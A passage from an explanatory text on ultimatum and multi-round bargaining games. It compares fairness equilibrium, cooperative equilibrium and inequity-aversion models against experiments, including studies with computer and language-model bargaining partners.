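With S = 1, the responder demands a third of the sum. Rabin does not say how many dollars make one unit of S, but whatever the unit, the formula implies that a responder who demands a third of one sum would demand only about 5 percent of a sum ten times as large. Rabin expects something like this, since he thinks the vast majority of people would accept $1 million out of $10 million. But the usual ultimatum results hold up at high stakes, so the share demanded seems to fall much more slowly than the formula implies.

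The proposer in this example never feels kindly towards the responder, because accepting an offer is no sacrifice for her. He keeps as much as her minimum allows, and all his generosity is strategic. This is close to Camerer's account, but it also means the model fails in the dictator game. A recipient with no say can be neither kind nor mean, so the model predicts that a dictator will keep everything, but most give something away. Rabin deliberately left out unconditional altruism and acknowledges that some of his stark results depend on this.

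Fairness equilibrium also doesn't single out one offer. With S = 1, every offer from a third of the sum to the whole sum is part of some equilibrium, provided the responder's minimum acceptable offer matches it. Breakdown is also an equilibrium, in which the proposer offers nothing and the responder insists on everything. *Expectation vs. Reality*, a 2024 study of how to solve games with belief-dependent payoffs by computer, handles this multiplicity by looking for equilibria that are best for the players jointly. In a small ultimatum game where both players have a moderate concern for reciprocity, it reports a fair offer that the responder accepts, giving each player 5.

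In Falk et al.'s four games, Rabin's formula gives the 8 and 2 division a kindness of −0.5 when the alternative was 5 and 5, and +0.5 when it was 10 and 0, if the responder would accept either offer. That agrees with the higher rejection rate in the 5 and 5 game. But the kindness is also −0.5 when the alternative was 2 and 8, where responders rejected significantly less often than in the 5 and 5 game. When the proposer had no alternative, his kindness is zero, so nobody should reject, yet some responders did. Fairness equilibrium explains some of the differences between the games but does not explain the rejections that inequity aversion can explain.

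### Cooperative equilibrium

In *A solution concept for games with altruism and cooperation*, Capraro (2013) starts from cooperation instead of reciprocity. He proposes that people forecast how a game would go if they formed coalitions, then play according to the best forecast. Capraro and colleagues extended the idea to bargaining. The steps below follow their definitions for an ultimatum game over $10.

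The model starts with an aggravation function, Agg(x, y), which measures how much it bothers a player to give up x and receive y instead. Aggravation is zero when x and y are equal, rises with x and falls with y. For small sums, the model uses x − y.

A coalition of both players then looks for fair outcomes. For each possible outcome, compare what every member receives with the coalition's total. In a split of $7 and $3 the proposer gives up $3 of the total and the responder gives up $7, so their aggravations differ by 4. An outcome is fair if this difference is as small as possible. If x is the responder's share of the sum, the aggravations are equal when

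Agg_P(1, 1 − x) = Agg_R(1, x)

This equation always has exactly one solution, x*, and if both players have the same aggravation function, x* = 0.5. A rejection is also fair by this definition, because neither player gives up anything out of a total of zero. The coalition discards it because an accepted offer of $5 is just as fair and pays both players more.

Each player next compares acting as a coalition with acting alone. The value of either arrangement to a player is

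v = (1 − τ) · (lowest payoff if the other player sticks to it) + τ · (lowest payoff if the other player deviates)

where τ is the probability that the other player deviates.

Acting alone has a value of zero for both players because the definition uses the worst Nash equilibrium of the ordinary game, in which the proposer offers nothing and the responder rejects.

Acting together means an accepted offer of $5. The responder could not gain by rejecting it, so the proposer is sure of her and his value is $5. She cannot be sure of him, because he would earn more by offering less, and in the worst case he offers her nothing. Capraro and colleagues estimate the probability of this from his incentive to deviate, I, and his possible loss, L:

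τ = I / (I + L)

He could earn $10 instead of $5 by offering nothing, an incentive of 0.5 of the sum. If she rejected, he would earn nothing instead of $5, a loss of 0.5 of the sum. So τ = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5, and her value is half of $5, or $2.50.

A game is Pareto solvable if one arrangement has the highest value for both players. This game is Pareto solvable because acting together is worth $5 to the proposer and $2.50 to the responder, while acting alone is worth nothing to either. The players then play the induced game, which contains only the original game's outcomes that give each player at least these amounts. The proposer can offer anything from $2.50 to $5, and the responder has to accept. A cooperative equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this induced game. A proposer who wants only money offers $2.50, so the predicted offer is 25 percent of the sum.

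Real offers are higher than that, and Capraro and colleagues explain the difference by generosity. The induced game is a dictator game in which the proposer holds $7.50 and the recipient already has $2.50. They therefore predict an offer of

0.25b + d(0.75b, 0.25b)

where b is the sum and d is what the same person would give as a dictator with three quarters of it, facing a recipient with one quarter. Someone who would give $1.50 in that position should offer $4 in the ultimatum game. They tested this by having the same online participants play both games.

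The method gives a simpler answer in the Nash demand game, where two players each demand part of a sum and get nothing if the demands add up to more than the sum. Any pair of demands that adds up to exactly the sum is a Nash equilibrium. The fair coalition again chooses $5 each, but here neither player can gain by deviating, because a larger demand would leave both with nothing. Since each can count on the other, acting together is worth the full $5 to each, and the induced game contains only the equal split. In the ultimatum game, the responder's guaranteed amount is lower because the proposer could profit from betraying her.

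### How firm is the 25 percent?

The figure depends on the formula for τ, which Capraro adopted because it seemed natural and fitted data from other games. In his 2013 paper, he concedes that later research may require a different way of valuing a coalition. The definition of Pareto solvable games only requires τ to be below 1 in the ultimatum game, so any guaranteed amount above zero and up to $5 would be consistent with the general theory.

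The proposer's loss of $5 also depends on the responder rejecting an offer of zero, even though rejection doesn't make her better off. The formula in Capraro and colleagues counts only replies that strictly raise the responder's payoff, so it would exclude this one. The calculation therefore needs Capraro's earlier definition, which also counts replies that leave her equally well off. Even then, almost the whole prediction would disappear if the rules required an offer of at least one cent, a change that hardly matters to actual players. Rejection would then cost the responder money, so the proposer would risk nothing by deviating, and the responder's guaranteed amount would fall to one cent.

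Capraro and colleagues predict that a rich proposer will offer more to a poor responder, because giving up money bothers him less and x* is therefore higher. This prediction holds τ constant. If each dollar bothers him half as much as it bothers her, x* is two thirds, and with τ still at 0.5 her guaranteed share rises to 33 percent. But their formula makes τ equal to x* whenever aggravation is proportional to the money given up. Her guaranteed share is then x*(1 − x*), which is 22 percent in this case and can never exceed 25 percent. A rich proposer would offer more only if his gift grew enough to offset her lower guaranteed share.

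### Joint gain or fear of rejection

Capraro and colleagues treat the pull towards joint welfare as the strategic motive and the gift as inequity aversion. An offer made up of these two parts resembles Camerer's textbook statement about proposers that "some of their generosity in ultimatum games is altruistic rather than strategic", which Capraro (2018) quotes in *Social versus Moral preferences in the Ultimatum Game*.

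The guaranteed quarter also depends on fairness, because it is half of what a player would get from an equal split, and the equal split comes from the fairness condition. In one of Capraro and colleagues' examples, a prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators earn 10 each, two defectors earn 2 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator earns 20 while the cooperator earns 1. The coalition chooses 10 each, although 20 and 1 add up to more, so it puts fairness ahead of joint gain. Fairness therefore affects the predicted ultimatum offer twice, through the guaranteed amount and through the gift.

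Fear of rejection has a smaller and stranger role. It lowers the value of acting alone, because the worst Nash equilibrium includes a rejection. If the model used subgame perfect equilibrium instead, acting alone would be worth nearly $10 to the proposer. He would then prefer to act alone while the responder would prefer to act together, so the game would no longer be Pareto solvable. The loss in the formula for τ also comes from the possibility of rejection, but the induced game then excludes rejection.

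This exclusion assumes that a tacit agreement binds both players. If the responder is certain to accept, a self-interested proposer would earn more by offering $1 than $2.50, and only the restriction on the game stops him. The responder also has no reason in the model to refuse the $1, because all her payoffs are in money. Excluding offers below 25 percent from the induced game does not predict what a responder will do when she receives one. Capraro and colleagues nevertheless cite the exclusion as their concept's explanation for why responders usually reject such offers.

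The single predicted offer depends on the further simplification that the responder can only accept or reject. If she can instead name a minimum acceptable offer, a minimum of $4 and an offer of $4 are also an equilibrium of the induced game, because both players get at least their guaranteed amounts and the proposer can't offer less without being rejected. The same is true of every matching pair from $2.50 to $5. The responder can then use her demands to keep offers above a quarter, which is much closer to what Camerer meant by strategy.

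Camerer's explanation and cooperative equilibrium also give different predictions when responders become more demanding. In Camerer's explanation, the proposer fears rejection, so he should raise his offer if he learns that this group of responders often refuses $3. In cooperative equilibrium, the guaranteed quarter does not change. The difference is clear in the four-type population that Fehr and Schmidt chose, where each type's gift in the modified dictator game follows from its guilt parameter.

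| Guilt parameter | Share of people | Gift when holding $7.50 against $2.50 | Offer in cooperative equilibrium | Offer in the Fehr-Schmidt model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | $0 | $2.50 | $3.33 |
| 0.25 | 30% | $0 | $2.50 | $4.44 |
| 0.6 | 40% | $2.50 | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| Average | | $1.00 | $3.50 | $4.33 |

In this population, a selfish proposer would earn $4.50 on average by following the cooperative prediction and $6.00 by offering $3.33. The guaranteed amount is too low for these responders because its calculation leaves out their envy.

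Evidence suggests that proposers take rejection rates into account. Capraro's 2018 review cites the four-country experiment by Roth and his co-authors, in which the most common ultimatum offer was the one that earned proposers the most given the actual rejection rates. The same review cites Haijin Lin and Shyam Sunder, who found that 60 percent of proposers offered more than the amount that maximized their earnings. Caution and generosity could each explain some of that excess. Neither finding requires a tacit agreement about a minimum.

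### Perfect cooperative equilibrium

Rong and Halpern (2014), in *Cooperative Equilibrium*, propose a concept with a similar name but a different logic. An outcome is a perfect cooperative equilibrium if each player gets at least as much as she could by choosing any strategy and having the other player make his best reply to it. In a prisoner's dilemma that pays 3 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection, the best reply to any strategy is to defect, which leaves the other player with at most 1. Mutual cooperation pays each player more than 1 and mutual defection pays exactly 1, so both are perfect cooperative equilibria.

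In a Nash demand game over 100 cents, no outcome meets this standard. If one player demands all 100, the other gets nothing whatever he demands, so demanding zero is one of his best replies, and she could then get the full 100. The same is true for him, and they can't both get 100. Rong and Halpern then look for the outcome that keeps the worse-off player as close to the standard as possible. The equal split leaves both players 50 cents short, and any other division leaves one of them more than 50 short. The fair outcome here follows from the players' equally strong claims, without an aggravation function or a guilt parameter.

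The same argument leads to an equal split in the ultimatum game if the responder can name a minimum acceptable offer. Rong and Halpern also define a version that allows players to punish each other, but every ultimatum offer satisfies it, so they concede that it predicts little about the game. They suggest instead that responders accept offers close enough to the best cooperative outcome and punish the rest, with a threshold that may depend on culture. For example, responders who accept up to 20 cents less than an equal split of a dollar reject anything below 30 cents. This allows rejection, which Capraro and colleagues' induced game does not, but the threshold is itself a minimum acceptable offer, and the theory doesn't determine it.

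Capraro objects that Rong and Halpern's approach is too rigid, because it predicts that players will always cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, while how often people actually cooperate depends on the payoffs.

### Solution concept or utility function

The best argument for cooperative equilibrium comes from games other than bargaining. In the traveler's dilemma, two players each claim an amount between 180 and 300. Both receive the lower claim, but the lower claimant also gets a bonus and the higher claimant pays an equal penalty. Selfish players should claim 180 however small the bonus is. With a bonus of 5, Capraro's formula predicts claims of about 296, and participants in an experiment by Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt averaged 295. With a bonus of 180, it predicts claims of 180, which about 80 percent of participants chose. Capraro made these predictions without estimating anyone's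 envy or guilt.

This advantage mostly disappears in the ultimatum game, where the prediction includes a gift that researchers have to measure separately for each person. A Fehr-Schmidt model also needs measured preferences, but it predicts rejections as well as offers. Capraro later became more sceptical, writing in his 2018 paper that cooperative equilibrium and similar concepts predict average offers reasonably well, but that there is no evidence that people reason in these ways. He now attributes high offers to inequity aversion and, to a lesser extent, self-interest.

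A concern for joint welfare doesn't require a new solution concept in any case. *Position Uncertainty in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (2025) sets out a utility function by Gary Charness and Rabin that includes it directly:

uᵢ = (1 − γ)πᵢ + γ[δ · (lowest payoff) + (1 − δ) · (sum of payoffs)]

Here γ is the weight on social welfare, and δ is the weight within social welfare on the person who is worst off. With both at 0.5, a responder who accepts $2 out of $10 has a utility of 4, and one who rejects it has a utility of 0. A responder accepts any positive offer for any γ and δ between 0 and 1, so this function explains rejections no better than cooperative equilibrium does.

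Intentions are a better reason to change the solution concept, because Rabin showed that payoffs that depend only on actions cannot represent them. In his equilibrium, a responder can see the same $2 offer as an insult from one proposer and a favour from another. Cooperative equilibrium lacks the Fehr-Schmidt model's account of rejection and cannot represent intentions either, since its coalition values depend only on money and the chance that the other player deviates.

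## Experiments that remove one of the two motives

Suppose a proposer offers $4 out of $10 instead of $3. He may want only money and expect responders to accept $3 80 percent of the time and $4 95 percent of the time. Offering $4 then earns him $5.70 on average, and offering $3 earns him $5.60. Or he may have a guilt parameter of 0.25 and expect responders to accept $3 90 percent of the time and $4 always. His expected utility is then 5.5 from offering $4 and 5.4 from offering $3. A selfish proposer with these more optimistic beliefs would have offered $3.

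Different combinations of preferences and beliefs can lead to the same offer, which creates an identification problem. An equal split could come from a fair-minded proposer or from a selfish one who thinks responders will refuse anything less. Economists usually get around the problem by assuming equilibrium, meaning that proposers know the true acceptance rates. If proposers are wrong about those rates, the economist will mistake their errors for fairness or selfishness. Carpenter (2003), in *Is fairness used instrumentally?*, criticizes earlier explanations of the equal split on these grounds, because each relied on a joint test of an assumption about preferences and an equilibrium concept.

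Experimenters can separate strategic incentives from inequity aversion by changing the game so that only one of them can affect people's choices, or by measuring people's preferences before the bargaining starts.

### Taking away the power to punish

*Fairness in simple bargaining experiments* (Forsythe, Horowitz and colleagues, 1994) removed the strategic motive by removing the responder's veto. Participants divided $5 or $10 in either an ultimatum game or a dictator game, and only some played for real money. Among those who did, offers in the ultimatum game differed from gifts in the dictator game, which counts against the hypothesis that fairness alone explains offers. Doubling the sum did not change this difference.

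Forsythe and colleagues got consistent results when they repeated the ultimatum and dictator games with pay, but their ultimatum results differed between sessions when participants were unpaid. A comparison between hypothetical offers and hypothetical gifts could therefore come out differently each time.

A dictator game removes the recipient's chance to respond as well as the threat of punishment, and either change could affect what proposers offer. In 1995, Gary Bolton and Rami Zwick separated the two with an impunity game, in which the responder can refuse her share but the proposer keeps his either way. They compared this with a treatment that kept the veto but hid each person's choices from the experimenter, in case proposers were being generous to make a good impression. Removing the power to punish had a much larger effect than hiding choices from the experimenter. In the impunity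 game, proposers nearly always took the larger share.

That is less generosity than Forsythe and his co-authors found among dictators, although punishment is impossible in both games. A proposer with a fixed guilt parameter should give the same amount in each. In *Dictator game giving*, Bolton, Katok and Zwick describe the results from the two games as seemingly inconsistent. Until someone explains the difference, estimates of how much people give without any threat, and of the remainder attributed to strategy, will depend on which game the experimenter uses.

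*Bounded Rationality in Bargaining Games* raises a doubt about the strategic motive. The study replicated the impunity game to investigate Bolton and Zwick's puzzling results, then altered it systematically. Almost nobody rejected an equal split, but proposers acted as if many responders would. Neither selfishness nor a concern for fairness explains this, even with some allowance for mistakes. The paper suggests that people sometimes fail to foresee the other player's decision even one step ahead. If so, removing the veto removes proposers' mistaken fears of rejection as well as their justified ones, so the resulting fall in offers does not measure accurate foresight.

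### Do the motives add up?

Subtracting dictator gifts from ultimatum offers to find the strategic part also assumes that proposers care equally about fairness whether or not the responder can reject the offer.

Suppose someone gives $3 as a dictator and offers $4 as a proposer. Subtracting the gift from the offer attributes $1 to strategy. But he may give the $3 because he feels solely responsible for a person who has no say. Once she can refuse, he may feel that she can look after herself, and without any fear of rejection he would give her only $1. Strategy would then account for $3 of his offer. The veto might also have the opposite effect, by making him see her as an equal partner with a claim to half. He gives $3 and offers $4 in either case, so these amounts can't show which explanation is correct.

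In *Procedural Justice in Simple Bargaining Games* (Shor, 2009), the proposer chooses the rules, including whether the receiver can veto the offer. A $3 offer may look different when the proposer chose to deny the receiver a veto than when the experimenter set the rules. If people judge procedures as well as amounts, changing the procedure also affects how fair an offer seems.

Even with fixed preferences, the two motives can overlap or reinforce each other, as they do in Fehr and Schmidt's population. The veto experiments establish that each motive affects average behaviour. To test whether the effects simply add up, an experimenter would need all four combinations of the two motives being present or absent, and a way to remove the fairness motive without changing proposers' expectations about rejection. The second is hard because proposers expect rejection mainly from responders who care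 about fairness.

### Responders with nobody to punish or teach

Sally Blount (1995) told some responders that another participant had made the offer and others that a computer had drawn it at random. Responders accepted unequal offers more often when the computer had drawn them.

The payoffs were the same in both cases, so part of what looks like inequity aversion is probably anger at the proposer. Some responders in Falk and his co-authors' game also refused when the proposer had no alternative, which suggests that anger is not the whole explanation.

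Responders who play several times may also have a strategic motive. By rejecting an offer, they might teach proposers to offer more in later rounds, even if they never meet the same proposer again. Abbink, Sadrieh and Zamir (1999) removed this motive by never telling proposers how responders had replied. Responders still rejected many offers, though doing so could not teach proposers anything. They rejected more when proposers did learn of the replies, and Abbink and colleagues conjecture that these responders wanted their group to have a reputation for toughness.

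In a repeated experiment, an estimate of envy that treats every rejection as a dislike of inequality will be too high if some responders refuse $3 today in the hope of $4 tomorrow. In Camerer's account, the proposer calculates strategically, but in repeated play the responder can too.

### Paying people by rank

Andreoni and Blanchard (2002), in *Testing Subgame Perfection Apart From Fairness in Ultimatum Games*, tried to remove fairness as a motive while keeping the responder's veto. They recruited 120 people from the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, who made one decision a day online for ten days about dividing 100 tokens. Proposers named an offer, and responders named the minimum they would accept.

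In the standard treatment, each person met a new partner every day, and a token was worth 5 cents. In the round-robin treatment, each proposer's offer faced all ten responders' demands, and everyone earned the average result. The tournament treatment differed from the round-robin only in payment. Andreoni and Blanchard ranked the ten proposers against each other and the ten responders against each other, and paid each person from nothing to $5 according to rank.

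Under this scheme, proposers and responders each share a fixed sum as a group, so a low offer doesn't change what either group earns in total. A responder who refuses 10 tokens lowers her own score, and if she pushes one proposer down the ranking, another moves up and collects the money. Fair-minded and selfish people therefore have the same reason to accept every offer, and the difference between the round-robin and tournament treatments measures the effect of fairness.

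For the first five days, responders demanded about 20 percent of the tokens in every treatment. Demands in the tournament then fell to about 10 percent by the last day, while those in the other treatments stayed near 20 percent. Andreoni and Blanchard conclude that fairness accounted for about half of responders' final demands and incomplete learning for the other half.

The proposers were less consistent. There were two sessions, and their average offers on the last day were as follows.

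| Treatment | Session 1 | Session 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 40.3% | 35.4% |
| Round robin | 39.6% | 39.2% |
| Tournament | 19.8% | 49.8% |

The first session seems to clearly support the two-motive explanation. Responders became less demanding once fairness had no role, and proposers halved their offers. In the second session, responders also became less demanding, but proposers kept offering half. Andreoni and Blanchard point out that demands varied much more in this session, with a standard deviation of 17.5 percent of the tokens, compared with 9.8 percent in the first. The best offer changed from day to day, which made it hard for proposers to find.

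That is plausible, but it rests on a comparison of two groups of ten proposers. If it is right, proposers can respond to the risk of rejection without being able to predict it. They would need stable feedback, and high offers might persist for days after the reason for them has gone.

The label "incomplete learning" also may not fit all the demands that remained in the tournament, since some responders may have understood the game perfectly well. A responder who demands 10 tokens loses nothing unless the offer is below 10. Offers averaged half the tokens in the second session, so responders had little reason to lower their demands to zero.

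### Measuring preferences first

Carpenter left both motives in place and measured preferences separately. His 120 students first took a ring test, in which they chose 24 times between two allocations of money between themselves and an anonymous other person. In one choice, the options were 10.6 experimental francs each, or 13 for the student and 7.5 for the other person, at 5 francs to the dollar. Some options involved losses. All the options lie on a circle when plotted on a graph with the student's money on the horizontal axis and the other person's on the vertical axis. The sum of a student's choices gives a direction on this graph, which determines the student's type.

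By this test, 59 percent of the students were egoists, who care mainly about their own money. Another 26 percent were cooperators, who also value the other person's money, and 2 percent were altruists, who care almost entirely about the other person's money. Another 12 percent were competitors, who will give up money to make the other person poorer.

The students then bargained for ten periods, alternating between a one-round ultimatum game and a two-round game with a shrinking sum. They offered about 45 percent of the sum on average, whether it shrank to three quarters or one quarter of its size after a rejection. Cooperators offered about 5 percentage points more than competitors, and altruists 13 points more. Egoists offered 3 points more than competitors, but this difference was not statistically significant.

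Carpenter asked everyone before the bargaining to guess how many others in the room had answered the ring test as they had, to find out whether egoists were bargaining strategically. Egoists who thought nobody was like them offered about 9 points more than egoists who thought everybody was. He concludes that egoists make fair offers when they expect to meet people who would reject unfair ones, while cooperators and altruists make fair offers to everyone.

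The pattern fits Camerer's strategic proposer, but Carpenter measured beliefs only indirectly, by asking participants how similar others were to them rather than which offers others would refuse. He also found that more egoistic people thought themselves more typical. An egoist who expects to meet other egoists may therefore offer less because he is greedier rather than because of his beliefs, so the identification problem remains. Egoists also had little reason to fear rejection by cooperators, who were slightly less likely than egoists to reject an offer of a given size.

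Competitors were the most likely to reject. They made up 9 to 19 percent of the participants in the four treatments but accounted for 18 to 38 percent of the rejections. Egoists accounted for at least as many rejections as competitors in every treatment, and usually for far more, so Carpenter's figures do not support his claim that competitors made most of the rejections.

The ring test can't detect Fehr-Schmidt inequity aversion, which makes rejections by egoists less surprising. Suppose a person with α = 0.5 and β = 0.25 judges each pair of payments by that utility function. Each point on the circle appears in two choices. She picks the point that gives her 14.5 and the other person 3.9 both times, never picks the point that costs her 14.5 and gives the other person 3.9, and picks every other point once. Her generosity when ahead and her envy when behind cancel out, so her choices add up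 to 29 francs for herself and nothing for the other person, and she scores as a perfect egoist.

The same calculation classifies all four types in Fehr and Schmidt's population as egoists, including those who would offer half even if they had no fear of rejection. Carpenter's egoists may therefore include many inequity-averse people. His results are good evidence that a constant regard for others affects offers, but they cannot show that the people he calls egoists are fair only for strategic reasons.

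### Replacing the partner with an AI

Replacing the human partner with a machine is another way to weaken the fairness motive, since nobody is worse off if the machine earns little. Eric Johnson and his co-authors used computer players for this purpose in a multi-round bargaining game. In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) used the language model GPT-5.4, which made and answered offers in real time.

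The 78 participants at the University of Osaka played ten rounds of a game with up to three stages, in which two players divided 100 points worth 40 yen each. The first player proposes a division. If the second player refuses, she makes a counteroffer, and if he refuses that, he makes a final offer. Each delay multiplies his points by 0.6 and hers by 0.4. A self-interested first player could keep almost everything at the final stage, so he would accept 60 at the second stage. That would leave her 40, worth 16 to her at the first stage, so the subgame perfect opening offer is 16.

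One group of 26 bargained with other people. A second group bargained with an AI whose points went to nobody. A third group bargained with an AI whose points could determine another participant's payment.

| Partner | Average opening offer by people | Equal splits, out of 130 offers | People's acceptance of opening offers below 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 41.7 | 27 | 85.3% |
| AI, points go to nobody | 38.2 | 9 | 86.0% |
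| AI, points may go to a participant | 38.3 | 11 | 97.6% |

People offered significantly less to an AI than to a human, but only by about 4 points. Fairness could be worth more than 4 points, because the AI also refused low offers, which gave people a strategic reason to avoid them. Fu and colleagues tested the same model separately, 100 times for each possible offer. It accepted 30 points in 62 percent of cases, 34 in 84 percent and 38 in 98 percent. When it refused, it usually offered the human 60, which is worth 36 after the delay. A proposer who accepts that counteroffer can therefore expect about 57 points from offering 30, 61.2 from offering 34 and 61.5 from offering 38. Offering more than 38 lowers the expected payoff, because the proposer gives up more points than the higher acceptance rate gains.

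The average offer to the AI was thus almost exactly what a selfish, well-informed proposer would have chosen, so fear of rejection could account for all of it. But Fu and colleagues did not ask participants which offers they thought their partner would accept, so the smaller offers to the AI might reflect either less concern for fairness or a different guess about what it would accept. Offers did not rise significantly when a person could benefit from the AI's points, but with so few participants, the study could have missed an increase of about 3 points.

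At first, responders seem to have treated humans and AI alike. The AI opened with 40 points almost every time, and refusing 40 could never earn a responder more, because they would need to keep all 100 points at the next stage to break even. Responders still refused 14 percent of the AI's opening offers when no one received its earnings, so envy of another person's earnings can't explain those refusals.

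Most rejections of the AI's offers came early, and people accepted close to 100 percent of its offers in the later rounds. In the last five rounds, people were significantly less willing to accept an unequal offer from a human than from an AI. The behavior of responders in Andreoni and Blanchard's experiment also began to differ between treatments only after about five rounds. In both experiments, beginners refused offers whether or not fairness was at stake, and the refusals that depended on fairness could be identified only once players had experience. A one-round experiment with inexperienced players could therefore overestimate inequity aversion.

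The third group's behaviour is harder to reconcile with the Fehr-Schmidt function. A responder who accepts 40 is behind no one if the AI's points go to nobody, but she could end up behind a real person if another participant may receive the other 60. Envy should make her more likely to refuse in the second case, yet people refused much less often. They seem to have cared more about not costing someone money than about being behind, perhaps because the person who stood to gain had not made the offer. This inference is somewhat indirect because Fu and colleagues told participants only that their own payment might depend on an AI's earnings and left them to work out that the same applied to others. Most said afterwards that they had understood the rule, but many said it had not strongly affected their decisions.

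## Bargaining over several rounds and what players look at

Fu and colleagues used a three-stage game that belongs to an older line of experiments in which two players take turns proposing how to divide a sum that shrinks after every refusal. Researchers can use such games to test whether bargainers look as far ahead as most hybrid models assume.

### Solving a three-round game

Camerer and Johnson (1993), in *Cognition and framing in sequential bargaining for gains and losses*, used a game that starts with $5.00. If the second player refuses the first player's offer, she proposes a division of $2.50. If the first player refuses that, he proposes a division of $1.25, and if she refuses again, both get nothing.

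Suppose both players want only money. In the third round she would accept an offer of almost nothing, so he could keep about $1.25. In the second round she would therefore have to offer him $1.25 and would keep the other $1.25. So in the first round he offers her $1.25 and keeps $3.75, and she accepts. His offer equals the second sum minus the third, whatever the first sum is.

The economist Ingolf Ståhl studied games like this, with a fixed last round, before Rubinstein analysed bargaining without one. Crawford (2013), in *Behavioural Economics*, explains that in equilibrium the first player gains everything that the two save by agreeing at once. Here they save $2.50, which the first player adds to the $1.25 he could get by waiting. The predicted offer depends heavily on the number of rounds. If the sum halves each time, the offer is almost nothing in a one-round game, $2.50 with two rounds,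 $1.25 with three and $1.88 with four, and it approaches $1.67 as the number of rounds grows. A selfish player who looks only one round ahead, and so treats the second round as the last, will offer $2.50. That is also an equal split, so a generous offer in the three-round game may come from short-sightedness.

Inequity-averse players with perfect foresight also work backward from the last round, but they compare utilities instead of amounts of money. Suppose both have α = 1 and β = 0.25 in the Fehr-Schmidt function and know this about each other. In the last round she would refuse anything below a third of $1.25, so he would offer 42 cents. Accepting would give her a utility of zero and him a utility of 0.73. In the second round she therefore has to offer him $1.08 to give him at least that much utility, which leaves her with a utility of 1.34. In the first round, accepting an offer of s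 gives her a utility of s − (5 − 2s), so he has to offer $2.11 for her utility to reach 1.34.

| Round | Sum | Proposer | Offer, selfish players | Offer, α = 1 and β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $1.25 | First player | Almost nothing | $0.42 |
| 2 | $2.50 | Second player | $1.25 | $1.08 |
| 1 | $5.00 | First player | $1.25 | $2.11 |

### The dispute of the 1980s

Ken Binmore, Avner Shaked and John Sutton published the first well-known test in 1985. Their game had two rounds, and the sum to be divided fell to a quarter after a refusal, so the equilibrium offer was 25 percent. In the first play, equal splits were the most common offers. When people who had been second players then took the first player's role, their most common offers were close to 25 percent. Binmore and his co-authors regarded the equal split as an obvious compromise for beginners, who play strategically once they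 understand the game. Güth and Tietz took the opposite view and wrote that "considerations of distributive justice seriously destroy the prospects of exploiting strategic power".

In 1988 Janet Neelin, Hugo Sonnenschein and Matthew Spiegel compared games with two, three and five rounds. All started with $5 to divide and had an equilibrium offer of about $1.25. Offers came close to that amount only in the two-round game. They were typically about $2.50 in the three-round game and $1.70 in the five-round game, which in each case was the sum that would remain in the second round. A selfish player who looks one round ahead would make these offers. A simple preference for equal splits cannot explain why offers were so much lower in the five-round game than in the three-round game.

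In 1989, Jack Ochs and Alvin Roth varied the number of rounds and each player's cost of delay. Equilibrium predicted neither the size of offers nor how they differed between versions of the game.

Some players in these experiments also made disadvantageous counteroffers, which are hard to reconcile with self-interest. They rejected an offer and then proposed a division that would give them less than they had just turned down. Zwick and Chen (1998) report in *What Price Fairness?* that such proposals made up 81 percent of counteroffers in Ochs and Roth's experiment and 65 percent in Neelin and her co-authors'. The figure was 75 percent in Binmore, Shaked and Sutton's first game.

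Suppose that in the three-round game the second player rejects $1.50 out of $5.00 and then proposes an equal split of the remaining $2.50, which gives her $1.25 if the first player accepts. A selfish player would not do this, but inequity aversion explains it. In the Fehr-Schmidt function, the first offer is worth 1.50 − 2α to her and the equal split is worth 1.25, so she prefers the equal split if α is above 0.125. Ochs and Roth concluded that bargainers dislike being treated unfairly themselves, not that they try to be fair to others. In their view, both sides search for the smallest offer that the other will accept.

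Short-sightedness could produce the same behaviour. A player who refuses $1.50 without checking how much the sum will shrink might discover only afterwards that half of what remains is $1.25. Researchers cannot tell from the offers and counteroffers alone whether she knew this when she refused.

### Recording what bargainers look at

Johnson, Camerer and colleagues (2002), in *Detecting Failures of Backward Induction*, recorded which sums people looked at while they bargained. A computer screen showed a box for each of the three rounds, and a player could see the sum inside only while holding the cursor over the box. Players could open the boxes as often as they liked but could not write anything down. The sums stayed close to $5.00, $2.50 and $1.25 but varied slightly from game to game, so players had to look them up each time. They also had a new partner in each game.

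The average offer was $2.11, between the equilibrium offer of $1.25 and an equal split of $2.50.

Someone who uses backward induction should open the third box first, then compare the third sum with the second, and look at the first sum last. Crawford (2006), in *Look-Ups as the Windows of the Strategic Soul*, reports that untrained players did almost the opposite. They mostly moved from earlier rounds to later ones. They spent 60 to 75 percent of their looking time on the first sum, 20 to 30 percent on the second and 5 to 10 percent on the third. Ten percent of players never looked at the third sum, and 19 percent never looked at the second.

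The selfish equilibrium offer is the second sum minus the third, so a player who never looked at one of those sums cannot have calculated it. The long looks at the first sum are weaker evidence. A selfish player with perfect foresight could almost ignore that sum, but an inequity-averse player needs it to work out how far behind an offer would leave the second player.

A player could also look at all three sums in any order, memorize them, and then solve the game in their head. To check whether looking reflects reasoning, Johnson and his co-authors taught some participants backward induction without telling them where to look. These participants then looked at the later sums first and quickly learned to make offers close to equilibrium. Among untrained players, those who looked more often at later rounds made offers somewhat closer to equilibrium, although Crawford calls this tendency weak.

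### Offers to computer players

Before the training, the same participants had bargained with a computer that they knew would act as a rational, self-interested player. Proposers had little reason to be generous to it and no envious responder to fear. In the working paper version of *Detecting Failures of Backward Induction*, Johnson, Camerer and colleagues (1998) report that the average offer to a computer was $1.84 before training and $1.22 after.

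The offers to computers are the main evidence against combining fairness with perfect foresight. In the worked example, two inequity-averse players with perfect foresight arrived at $2.11, the average offer between people. Values of α and β that produce this offer are easy to find, so offers between people cannot rule out such a model. But the same proposer should offer a computer only $1.25, since he can work out that it will accept this amount, and the actual average was 59 cents higher. Guilt towards whoever pays for the experiment would not explain the difference, because a β of 0.25 is too low to make him offer more than necessary.

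Untrained players' offers to people exceeded equilibrium by 86 cents. Replacing the human partner removed 27 cents of this excess, about 31 percent, and training removed the rest. The working paper therefore attributes most of the departure from equilibrium to limited computation and some to fairness. Crawford (2015), in *Measuring cognition in economic decisions*, instead attributes roughly half to cognitive limits and half to responders' desire for revenge and proposers' expectation of it.

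The working paper's division is closer to the average offers, though neither division matches them exactly. Part of the 27 cents may reflect uncertainty about how another person will reply rather than fairness. But a player who reasons poorly may not realize that a selfish computer will accept less than a person would, in which case the small drop understates the effect of fairness. The drop was also small when Fu and colleagues replaced a human partner with an AI.

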